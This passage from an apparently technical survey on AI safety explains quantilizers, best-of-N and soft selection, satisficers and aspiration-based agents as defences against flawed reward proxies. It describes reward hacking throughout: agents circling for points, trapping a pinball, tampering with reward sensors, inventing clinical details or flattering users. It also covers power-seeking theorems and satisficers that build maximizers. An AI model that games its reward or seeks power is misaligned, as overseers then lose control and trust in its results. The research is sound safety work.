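The correlation r is also unknown in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the penalty using the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The value they chose ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. If a developer sets r too high, the guarantee won't hold.

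A developer can avoid most of this measurement by building the limit into the selection rule. If the system chooses among N independent draws from the base distribution, no output becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base, however the evaluator scores the draws. A quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score possible under a given limit on this increase.

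## Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the candidates in a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, quantilizing makes precise the older idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose a system is meant to lower cancer rates, but a badly written score gives a high rank to a plan to make people die of some other disease first. People trying to cure cancer almost never choose such a plan, so a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions will rarely choose it either.

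### How a quantilizer chooses

Let P(x) be the probability of candidate x under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer ranks the candidates from highest to lowest score and includes them in that order until their base probabilities add up to q. Each included candidate gets probability P(x)/q, and the rest get zero. If the last included candidate would take the total past q, it gets only the remaining probability, which is less than P(x)/q. No candidate's density ratio is therefore greater than 1/q.

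With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that picks the highest-scoring candidate that distribution can produce.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and the only harmful one, which does 100 units of damage, ranks first because of a flaw in the model. The maximizer always chooses that plan, so its expected damage is 100. A random draw from the base has an expected damage of 0.01. The 0.01-quantilizer picks evenly among the top 100 plans, so it chooses the harmful one 1 percent of the time and has an expected damage of 1.

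The table shows what the system gains in return if the plans' scores are in the same units as the damage and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Expected damage | Score minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random plan) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.026 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |
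| 0.0001 (the maximizer) | 3.9 | 100 | −96.1 |

As with best-of-N, an intermediate setting gives the best result, here a q of about 0.026. If all plans had the same score, q = 1 would be best, because moving away from the base distribution would add risk and gain nothing.

### The guarantee and its optimality

Suppose each candidate causes some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. A quantilizer makes no candidate more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. By the density-ratio bound from the previous section, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The example with 10,000 plans reaches this limit exactly because the quantilizer keeps the only harmful plan.

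Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee if the designer knows only that the base's expected cost is at most some number k. Suppose a selection rule's largest density ratio is m, and the whole cost falls on a candidate with that ratio. If the candidate's base probability is p, its cost can be as high as k/p without raising the base's expected cost above k. The rule chooses it with probability m·p, so the rule's expected cost can be as high as m·k. A rule's worst case therefore depends only on its largest density ratio.

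Suppose a rule can give each candidate x a probability of at most m·P(x). It gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring candidate its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is the quantilizer with q = 1/m, so no other rule with the same worst case has a higher average score.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this counts against some common ways of combining imitation with optimization. Suppose an agent adds a bonus for typical behavior to each plan's score and then carries out the plan with the highest total. In the example, it chooses one plan with certainty, which makes that plan 10,000 times more likely than under the base distribution. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so the agent's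 expected cost has no upper limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the costs fall on the plans whose probability the rule raises most. A designer who knows more about the costs can do better. For example, if all the dangerous plans use a certain tool, the designer can remove the tool and optimize harder over the remaining plans.

### When the score leaves out benefits too

The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make a plan worse. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base. In Taylor's setting, the hidden part is never positive. Carey extends her theorem to hidden benefits of up to b per plan. The quantilizer's true reward is then at least

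average proxy reward − k/q − b·(1 − q)/q.

Even small hidden benefits can greatly weaken this guarantee. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the hidden loss is at most 1 if no plan has a hidden benefit. If plans can have hidden benefits of up to 1, the limit rises to 100. The loss reaches that limit if the bottom 99 percent of plans each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the top 1 percent each have a hidden loss of 100. The base's average hidden effect is still −0.01, but the quantilizer picks only from the top 1 percent, so its hidden loss is always 100.

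Carey also works out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions about the hidden part:

| Hidden part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited above, unlimited below | A quantilizer, with q depending on the scores and on k |
| Limited below, unlimited above | Either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitating the base |

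If no plan's hidden loss can exceed some limit, the maximizer's loss can't exceed it either. A quantilizer may lose just as much, since the plans it discards may have all the hidden benefits, and its average score is no higher than the maximizer's. If the hidden part has no limits, any departure from the base can be disastrous. A plan that the strategy chooses less often than the base does may have an enormous benefit, and one that it chooses more often may have an enormous loss, while the base's average stays the same.

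Taylor's assumption is most plausible for narrow tasks, where people can put nearly everything good about a plan into the score. It is doubtful for AI systems that act on their own in the wider world, where even ordinary actions can have large indirect effects, good or bad, so only imitation has a guarantee for these systems.

### Finding a base distribution

A quantilizer also needs a base distribution that it can sample from, and the usual suggestion is human behavior. Developers have only recorded human actions, so they must train a model to produce similar ones. If the model can predict a person's next action almost perfectly, the quantilizer has almost no alternatives to choose from. If the model predicts people badly, some of the variety comes from its mistakes, which there is no reason to trust.

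In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum GreaterWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The base distribution must also be both safe and competent. If one human plan in a million solves a problem, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the risk accumulates.

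### Tests on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward differs from the true one, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the fraction q of recordings with the highest proxy reward, for q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared them with a network trained to imitate all the recordings and with an optimizer that learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy reward.

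| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (901 recordings) | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot (3,835) | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
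| Video Pinball (380) | The game's score | The score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got a higher true reward. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the results support this only for the optimizer and, in Hopper, for the quantilizer with the smallest q.

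The theory did not predict well which task the quantilizers would do best on. Only Video Pinball meets Taylor's assumption, because its penalty can only lower the reward, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper. There, people who leaned further forward also tended to do better at the task itself, so the recordings with the highest proxy reward were good to imitate.

Carey gives two reasons why the quantilizers might fall short of the guarantee. They learn from only a sample of the base, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. The small number of recordings may have made this worse, since the top 1 percent is about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little for training a network to play a game. The three tasks show that quantilizing can prevent the optimizer's failures, but plain imitation also prevented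 them and usually did at least as well.

### Corrupted rewards

A system may also learn from a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds it gets the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, but in a few corrupt states the observed reward is wrong. Without further assumptions no agent can do well, because the robot can't tell whether the reading for showering or for baking cakes is false.

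They then add the assumptions that only a fraction f of the states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that for any threshold δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. Even then, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can miss almost all of the available true reward, and so can an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to correct for it.

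Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are among these and are worth nothing. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This lower bound is largest when the threshold δ is 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is 0.968 and the average true reward is at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1.

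Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Learner with soft selection of actions | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
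|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better than the other learners when there were several goal tiles, but individual runs varied widely because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. Picking evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile should give averages of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 on the grids with one, two and four goal tiles. The results are close to these averages with two and four goal tiles but far lower with one goal tile and a high threshold, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why.

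Randomizing does little to protect an agent if most policies with a high observed reward pass through the same corrupt state, because a random choice among them will usually lead there. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general quantilizer that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. It is unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every policy.

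Quantilizing would probably sacrifice little reward in some cases and a lot in others. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up about 20 percent of the observed reward and choose from a wide range of winning strategies. An agent might gain much more than 20 percent by tampering with its own sensors, and a quantilizer would have to give up that larger gain to avoid tampering.

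### Comparison with an optimizer limited to a few bits

One objection is that a quantilizer is hardly weaker than a perfect optimizer with a very short output. An output of n bits can name one of 2ⁿ strategies, so a 0.01-quantilizer corresponds to about 6.6 bits and a one-in-a-million quantilizer to about 20. An optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits, plus a fixed number of extra bits, scores as well as a q-quantilizer. For some base distributions, the quantilizer also scores as well as the optimizer, up to a fixed number of bits.

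To see why the first half holds, suppose a fixed pseudorandom program generates a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ strategies is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so one will probably appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. A few more than n bits are enough to specify that entry's position, so the optimizer can do at least as well as the quantilizer's cutoff.

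If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with short programs more likely than long ones, the highest-scoring n-bit program has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability picks only programs that score at least as well.

When a 0.01-quantilizer samples from human plans, it makes a harmful plan at most a hundred times likelier than it is in the base distribution. An optimizer with 6.6 bits of output has no such limit. A few bits may be enough for a powerful optimizer to cause a disaster, since twenty bits and a small overhead might specify a short program that builds a stronger optimizer. This argument does not automatically apply to quantilizers, because the equivalence between the two methods concerns scores, not harm. The equivalence also works in both directions only if the base resembles a distribution over random programs,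 and there is no known reason to think that a random program with a high score is safe.

A related objection is that a system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly deliver that result. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilize. If people almost never build a maximizer to do their work, the quantilizer will rarely do so. The strength of this reply depends on how rare such plans are and on the quantilizer's cutoff. If one base plan in 10,000 starts a maximizer and all such plans rank at the top, a 0.01-quantilizer will start a maximizer 1 percent of the time.

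### Choosing q without seeing the harm

The best q depends on where the harmful plans are in the ranking, which the designer can't see. A quantilizer mostly chooses mediocre plans if q is too large, and may have only harmful plans to choose from if q is too small. Suppose that plans with 100 units of damage make up the top 0.5 percent of the ranking. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses one of them 5 percent of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer half the time and a 0.005-quantilizer every time. The guarantee still holds, but it bounds expected damage by the base's expected damage, here 0.5, divided by q, so the bound is very weak when q is small.

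Sometimes no value of q helps, because every plan with a high score is harmful. The score itself is then the problem, and a quantilizer will do badly for the same reason a maximizer does.

A designer might instead let the system choose at random among all plans that score within, say, 5 percent of the best. This avoids mediocre plans but makes harmful ones more likely, since the plans near the maximum may all be harmful. It also sets no fixed limit on the density ratio. If only one plan in a million scores that well, the rule makes such plans a million times more likely.

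Designers can also arrange the task so that a safe plan gets the top score. They might ask a system for a single paperclip, give no credit for extras, and provide wire and simple machines. If one safe plan gets the top score, many similar plans probably do too, and a quantilizer is likely to choose one of them. This relies on people being able to tell that a safe plan exists, which is fairly easy for a paperclip and much harder for a task that nobody knows how to do.

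### Quantilizers and power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that some quantilizers share maximizers' tendency to seek power. They illustrate this tendency with Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three different values can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, each representing a different goal. For four of the six goals, the cherry or the apple has the highest value, so a maximizer goes right and stays alive.

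A quantilizer whose base gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third behaves in the same way. With q = 1/3, it picks the best outcome, just as the maximizer does. With q = 2/3, it picks evenly between the best two, so it is certain to survive in two of the six orders and has an even chance in the other four. Death is therefore not more likely than survival in any order.

In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any goal make the quantilizer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for best-of-N sampling from a uniform distribution. A system that stays switched on and controls resources can usually reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, and in this sense these decision rules tend to seek power.

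Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers assumes a base that gives every outcome the same probability, which is not a trusted base. As in the earlier example of the superintelligent robot with a random goal, most of the outcomes that a very capable system could bring about may be terrible, so a uniform draw from them would often be terrible too. If the base is instead human behavior, and people disable a safety system once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer will disable it at most once in 10,000 actions, whatever its goal. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee, but it does refute the idea that choosing at random among good options is safe in itself.

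The theorem also counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, though designers don't choose goals that way. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Taking the best of N draws is the simplest way to approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Both limit the density ratio to N, so they have the same guarantee. In the example with 10,000 plans, taking the best of 100 draws selects the flawed plan 0.995 percent of the time, so its expected damage is 0.995, almost the same as the 0.01-quantilizer's. Its average score is lower, 2.51 compared with about 2.67, because 100 draws sometimes include no plan from the top 1 percent.

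A system can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing more candidates, M in total, and picking one of the top j at random. A candidate with base probability P(x) appears M·P(x) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/j chance of being picked. Its density ratio is therefore at most M/j.

| Method | Largest possible density ratio | Average score, bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 draws | 100 | 2.51 |
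| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 draws | 100 | 2.65 |
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 2.67 |

Best-of-N is the case j = 1. Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 takes ten times as many draws as best-of-100 and raises the average score by about 0.14 standard deviations, so it is worthwhile mainly when candidates take little computing to generate and score.

The two methods also use the scores differently. Best-of-N always chooses the flawed plan if it is among the draws. A quantilizer ignores differences in score above the cutoff, so it is no more likely to choose the top-scoring plan than any equally common plan that it keeps. This makes almost no difference to the expected damage over many independent batches. It matters when a developer reuses one batch of candidates for many decisions, because best-of-N would then choose a flawed plan in that batch every time, while a quantilizer would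 choose it only occasionally.

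## Soft selection and satisficing

Soft selection is a compromise between best-of-N and a quantilizer. The system is more likely to pick a candidate with a higher score, but never certain to. A satisficing system has no preference for higher scores among options that meet a set standard.

### Soft best-of-N

Exponential tilting reweights the whole base distribution, which a developer usually can't do. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a sample instead. The system draws N candidates from the base distribution, scores them, and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score). With β = 1 and three candidates that score 1, 2 and 3, the chances are 9, 24 and 67 percent.

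The designer sets both N and β. With β = 0 the method returns a random draw from the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches best-of-N. Papers often report a temperature, 1/β, instead of β, so a high temperature means weak selection.

As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the exact tilt. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the exact tilt from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. For β = 5, this bound is 0.37 nats with a hundred candidates and 0.04 with a thousand. For β = 10, it is still 5.5 nats with a thousand, because the number of candidates needed to reach a given bound grows roughly as e^β.

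Soft selection can also achieve a higher score than best-of-N at the same divergence. In the paper's example, a model gives three answers with probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 percent, which score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The best of ten draws has an average score of 0.42 at a KL divergence of 1.23 nats. Exact tilting reaches 0.53 at the same divergence, and soft best-of-N comes close to 0.53 with enough candidates.

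Since the system still chooses among N independent draws, no candidate becomes more than N times likelier. If scores lie within a range of width R, the limit is tighter:

largest density ratio ≤ N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−βR)).

With a thousand candidates and βR = 3, the limit is about 20. A quantilizer with the same limit has a higher average proxy score, as the optimality proof in the previous section implies. Soft selection is useful when the designer wants to randomize among near-ties but still favor a candidate that is clearly better. Favoring high scorers also exposes it to a flawed candidate that scores far above the rest.

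### Tilting without a limit on scores

Suppose one output in a million is flawed, and the evaluator gives it a positive score and every sound output a score of 0. The table shows how often a system with β = 2 picks the flawed output.

| Score of the flawed output | Exact tilting | Soft best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 5 | 2.2 percent | 0.096 percent |
| 10 | 99.8 percent | 0.1 percent |

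Under exact tilting, as the score of a flawed output with a base probability of one in a million rises, its density ratio approaches one million and the system chooses it almost every time. For a base probability of one in a billion, the ratio would approach one billion. No β above zero sets a limit that holds for every flaw, because a high enough score can always make up for a small β. Soft best-of-1,000 chooses the one-in-a-million output at most 0.1 percent of the time, because that output is usually not among the draws.

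Replacing each score with its rank also restores a limit on how much more likely any candidate can become. If u is the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a candidate, weighting each candidate by exp(βu) makes none of them more than β/(1 − e^(−β)) times as likely as before, which is just over 10 for β = 10. A flawed output that scores a million then gets no more weight than it would if it scored slightly above the rest.

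Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a simple way to approximate tilting by rank. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. The only setting is μ, which can be any positive number. At the same average rank, the method's KL divergence from the base is at most 0.007 nats higher than the exact tilt's. Ordinary best-of-N is already close, with a gap of only about 0.02 nats even for two candidates.

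Best-of-Poisson draws μ + 1 candidates on average, and it makes any candidate at most μ + 1 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/(μ + 1) has the same worst-case guarantee.

### The point where selection begins to hurt

A cap on the density ratio doesn't tell a developer which setting gives the best results. Khalaf and colleagues consider settings, such as N or μ, that raise both the average proxy score and the KL divergence when increased. They say reward hacking occurs if the average true reward falls once the setting passes some value, while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. They call that value the hacking threshold.

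Their toy example has a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a candidate's rank by proxy score. The reward is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the very top. With the highest possible reward scaled to 1, a random draw averages 0.19. The average for best-of-N peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

According to their main theorem, the average true reward can turn at most once as selection gets stronger, whatever the true reward is, provided it is bounded. That is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rank lies between 0.40 and 0.60 or between 0.990 and 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average value of best-of-N is then

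0.6^N − 0.4^N + 0.999^N − 0.99^N.

This rises from 0.209 with one candidate to 0.218 with two, falls to 0.085 with eight, rises to 0.70 with 255, and falls towards zero after that. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the gain.

The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson if the true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. The effect of slightly increasing N is a weighted sum of the reward's slopes at every rank, and the weight shifts toward high ranks as N grows. If the slope is positive up to some rank and negative above it, then once the negative part outweighs the positive part, it continues to do so as N grows. With at most one change of direction, more selection can help throughout, hurt throughout, help and then hurt, or hurt and then help.

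### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the best setting. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from experts or from a better evaluator that takes too much computing to run on every answer. It doesn't need the language model's probabilities. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the N at which the average true reward r(u) stops changing, by solving

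∫ r(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

over ranks from 0 to 1, and rounding N to a whole number.

For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune keeps the number of candidates fixed and adjusts β. The right β is the one at which higher-scoring candidates no longer tend to have a higher true reward, averaged over many pools with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee of a single turning point does not cover this method, and that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

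The equation also holds at a minimum, so if selection hurts before it helps, HedgeTune may find the worst setting. A developer has to compare the result with other settings, including no selection.

Labels are a harder problem because a random sample contains few of the answers that selection favours. When the best of 500 candidates is selected, half of all winners come from the top 0.14 percent of the ranking, and a thousand random labelled answers contain only one or two from that region. If a rare flaw is missing from the labelled answers, HedgeTune will not account for it. The penalty on unusual answers that Yu and colleagues tested needs no true scores, but a developer can't use it to determine how much selection is best.

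Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5 percent, with about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N.

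They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was worse with fewer comparisons and when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Soft selection with a well-chosen β matched best-of-N's peak and then stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. In some runs the proxy was so poor that the best β was zero. In others, the true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at large N, so a developer can't assume the first decline is permanent.

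These results show how well soft selection can work when β is set correctly. The researchers used true scores to find that value, so the gain in practice depends on how well a developer can calibrate β.

### The loss from training against a flawed judge

Training a model under a KL penalty also approximates exponential tilting, but it has no limit of N draws to fall back on. An earlier section described a bound by Dandapanthula and colleagues that shows how the loss depends on β. They judge a model by its average true reward minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the original. The regret is how much lower this is for a model trained on the judge than for one trained on the true reward:

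regret ≤ (β/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the judge's error on a chosen distribution of outputs. The path between the two trained models consists of the tilted models for every mixture of the judge's score and the true reward, and C is the largest ratio of any path model's density to the chosen distribution's density. The regret equals β times a weighted integral of the error's variance along the path, with weights that add up to one half. The variance under any model on the path is at most CV, so the regret is at most βCV/2.

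Only variation in the error matters, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the selection. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates one output in a thousand, V is about 0.004 on the original model's outputs. With β = 1, C is 2.7, the bound is 0.005 and the actual regret is 0.003. With β = 10, C is 957, the bound is 19 and the regret is 1.6. The bound is loose at high β, but it correctly shows that regret can be much larger there.

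The theorem assumes training produces an exact tilt, which real training only approximates. It also compares two models at the same β, so a small regret doesn't mean the model is good. Unlike a quantilizer's guarantee, which holds for any evaluator, this one requires the judge to be accurate on outputs that optimization might favor.

Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes against a judge that rewarded complete documentation, and used a stronger language model as the reference. Before training, 1.6 percent of the model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When they corrected the judge with eight labelled notes from the original model, the share after training was 19.8 percent. When the eight notes came from their proposed distribution instead, it was 1.0 percent.

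In a second test, the judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. Tilting with β = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels on the original model's answers, but 256 labels on answers from the proposed distribution brought it down to 2.1 percent.

### Satisficers

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely search for the best option and instead take the first one that meets a standard they find acceptable, which he called satisficing. If the options are drawn from a trusted base distribution, satisficing is the same as accepting the first sample that passes a check.

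In writing about AI, a satisficer is usually an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values paperclips and has a target of nine. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, it has no reason to make more or to keep recounting them. An agent that maximized the probability of having at least nine would keep counting, because it could always become slightly more certain.

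Armstrong argues that a satisficer could reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes picks a lower one. Becoming a maximizer with the same goal therefore yields at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer, unless the change takes too many resources or others punish it. If the satisficer could have reached its target without changing, it will also reach it by changing.

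The argument shows only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would prefer to. The agent is indifferent among plans that reach the target, and its definition doesn't specify which it will pick. It may just make ten paperclips if it considers simple plans first, or build a maximizer if that is the easiest way to be confident of success. A quantilizer doesn't leave this open, because its base distribution determines how often it considers each plan.

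### Policies that aim at a target

An agent can also aim for a target where too much is as unacceptable as too little. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call such a target an aspiration, meaning a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each.

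The method requires a world model with a finite number of situations, known probabilities, and no way to return to an earlier situation. For a single quantity, it works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected total the agent could reach from each situation and after each action.

The agent then works forwards. Suppose it has to deliver an average of 10 crates:

1. It picks any action it likes, at random or by a safety criterion. If the action can still lead to an average of 10, the agent takes it and keeps the target.
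2. If the action can lead only to averages between 12 and 20, the agent adds a second one that pulls the other way, such as an action whose averages lie between 4 and 9. It takes the first with probability one third, aiming at 12, and the second with probability two thirds, aiming at 9. The average is 12/3 + 18/3 = 10.
3. After the action, the agent sets a new target according to what happened. Suppose an action with a range of 8 to 16 leads with equal chance to a situation with a range of 6 to 14 or to one with a range of 10 to 18. The target of 10 lies a quarter of the way up the action's range, so the new target is a quarter of the way up the new range, 8 or 12. These again average 10.

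The agent repeats these steps until the task ends. *Aspiration-based designs 2* proves that such a procedure meets a single target in expectation whenever the target is feasible. For *d* quantities, Dima and colleagues replace each range with a shape whose *d* + 1 corners each correspond to a reference policy. They then move and shrink the set of acceptable totals to fit inside that shape. This also lets a designer set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95 percent chance of finishing the job and at most a 1 percent chance of breaking anything.

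The guarantee concerns only the average, and a policy that delivers 20 crates half the time and none the other half also averages 10. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest favoring actions that reduce the variance. They also suggest avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, and staying close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against simply minimizing variance, unpredictability or distance from the default policy, since that would be another form of extreme optimization. Instead, the agent should use soft selection and be less likely to pick actions that score badly on these measures.

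If the initial aspiration is a minimum with no upper limit, the agent begins as a satisficer. The algorithm then shrinks later targets to fit the available ranges, which may give them upper limits below the maximum. The agent therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. With a single quantity, setting the later targets differently turns the method into a form of quantilizing.

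The main method has no base distribution, so it doesn't limit how much more likely a harmful action becomes. Dima and colleagues argue that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be special in a harmful way, but this argument fails if most of the ways to reach the target are harmful. A quantilizer with a trusted base still limits how much more likely harmful actions become in that case, though it isn't guaranteed to reach any particular total.

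An aspiration-based agent has less reason than a maximizer to exploit an error that makes a plan look exceptionally good, because it doesn't need an exceptional result. Such errors can still affect it, because the top of each range of targets comes from a policy that maximizes within the model. If the model overrates that policy, the agent may accept a target it can't actually reach, or set the wrong probabilities when it mixes two actions. A target near the top of the range also leaves it few options besides maximizing.

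## Early stopping: limits on candidates, training steps and planning depth

A system can also optimize less by stopping sooner. A developer might cap the number of candidates the system tests, end its training after a set number of steps, or restrict how many steps ahead it plans. These limits are easy to enforce because they only require counting. The right limit is harder to choose because it depends on errors in the model that the developer hasn't found.

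### Capping the number of candidates

Suppose that a fraction p of the base distribution is flawed, and that the developer accepts a risk δ of choosing a flawed candidate in any one decision. The chance that a search over N candidates draws a flawed one is at most N × p, so the risk stays within δ if

N ≤ δ/p.

If p is one in a million and δ is 0.1 percent, the system may test up to 1,000 candidates. The draws don't have to be independent, but each must come from a distribution with flaw rate p. The rule therefore doesn't cover a planner like the one in the door task, which draws each round of candidates from a distribution fitted to the previous round's best.

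Learning p takes far more work than the search itself. As an earlier section explained, a clean audit of n random candidates shows with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/n. To justify a cap of N, 3/n has to be at most δ/N, so the audit needs

n ≥ 3N/δ

candidates. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 percent, that is 3 million audited candidates without a single flaw. If the audit turns up one flaw, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Every candidate added to the search adds 3,000 to the audit.

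Lowering the cap on candidates shrinks the audit proportionally more than it shrinks the gain. If candidates' values are normally distributed and the evaluator is perfect, a cap of 100 keeps 77 percent of the gain from a cap of 1,000 and needs a tenth of the audit.

The developer can also audit winners instead of random candidates. If the developer runs 3,000 independent searches over 1,000 candidates each and every winner is sound, the chance of a flawed winner is below 0.1 percent with the same confidence. The searches still generate 3 million candidates, but people examine only 3,000. The 0.1 percent bound applies only to the evaluator and the kind of task that produced the winners, so a developer who retrains the evaluator has to repeat the audit. That isn't necessary after an audit of random candidates, which allows for the worst case, in which every flawed candidate outranks every sound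 one, and so applies to any evaluator.

### Stopping training before the true reward falls

Training changes the policy in small steps instead of picking among independent draws, so a cap on training steps needs a different justification. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive one from geometry for tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation.

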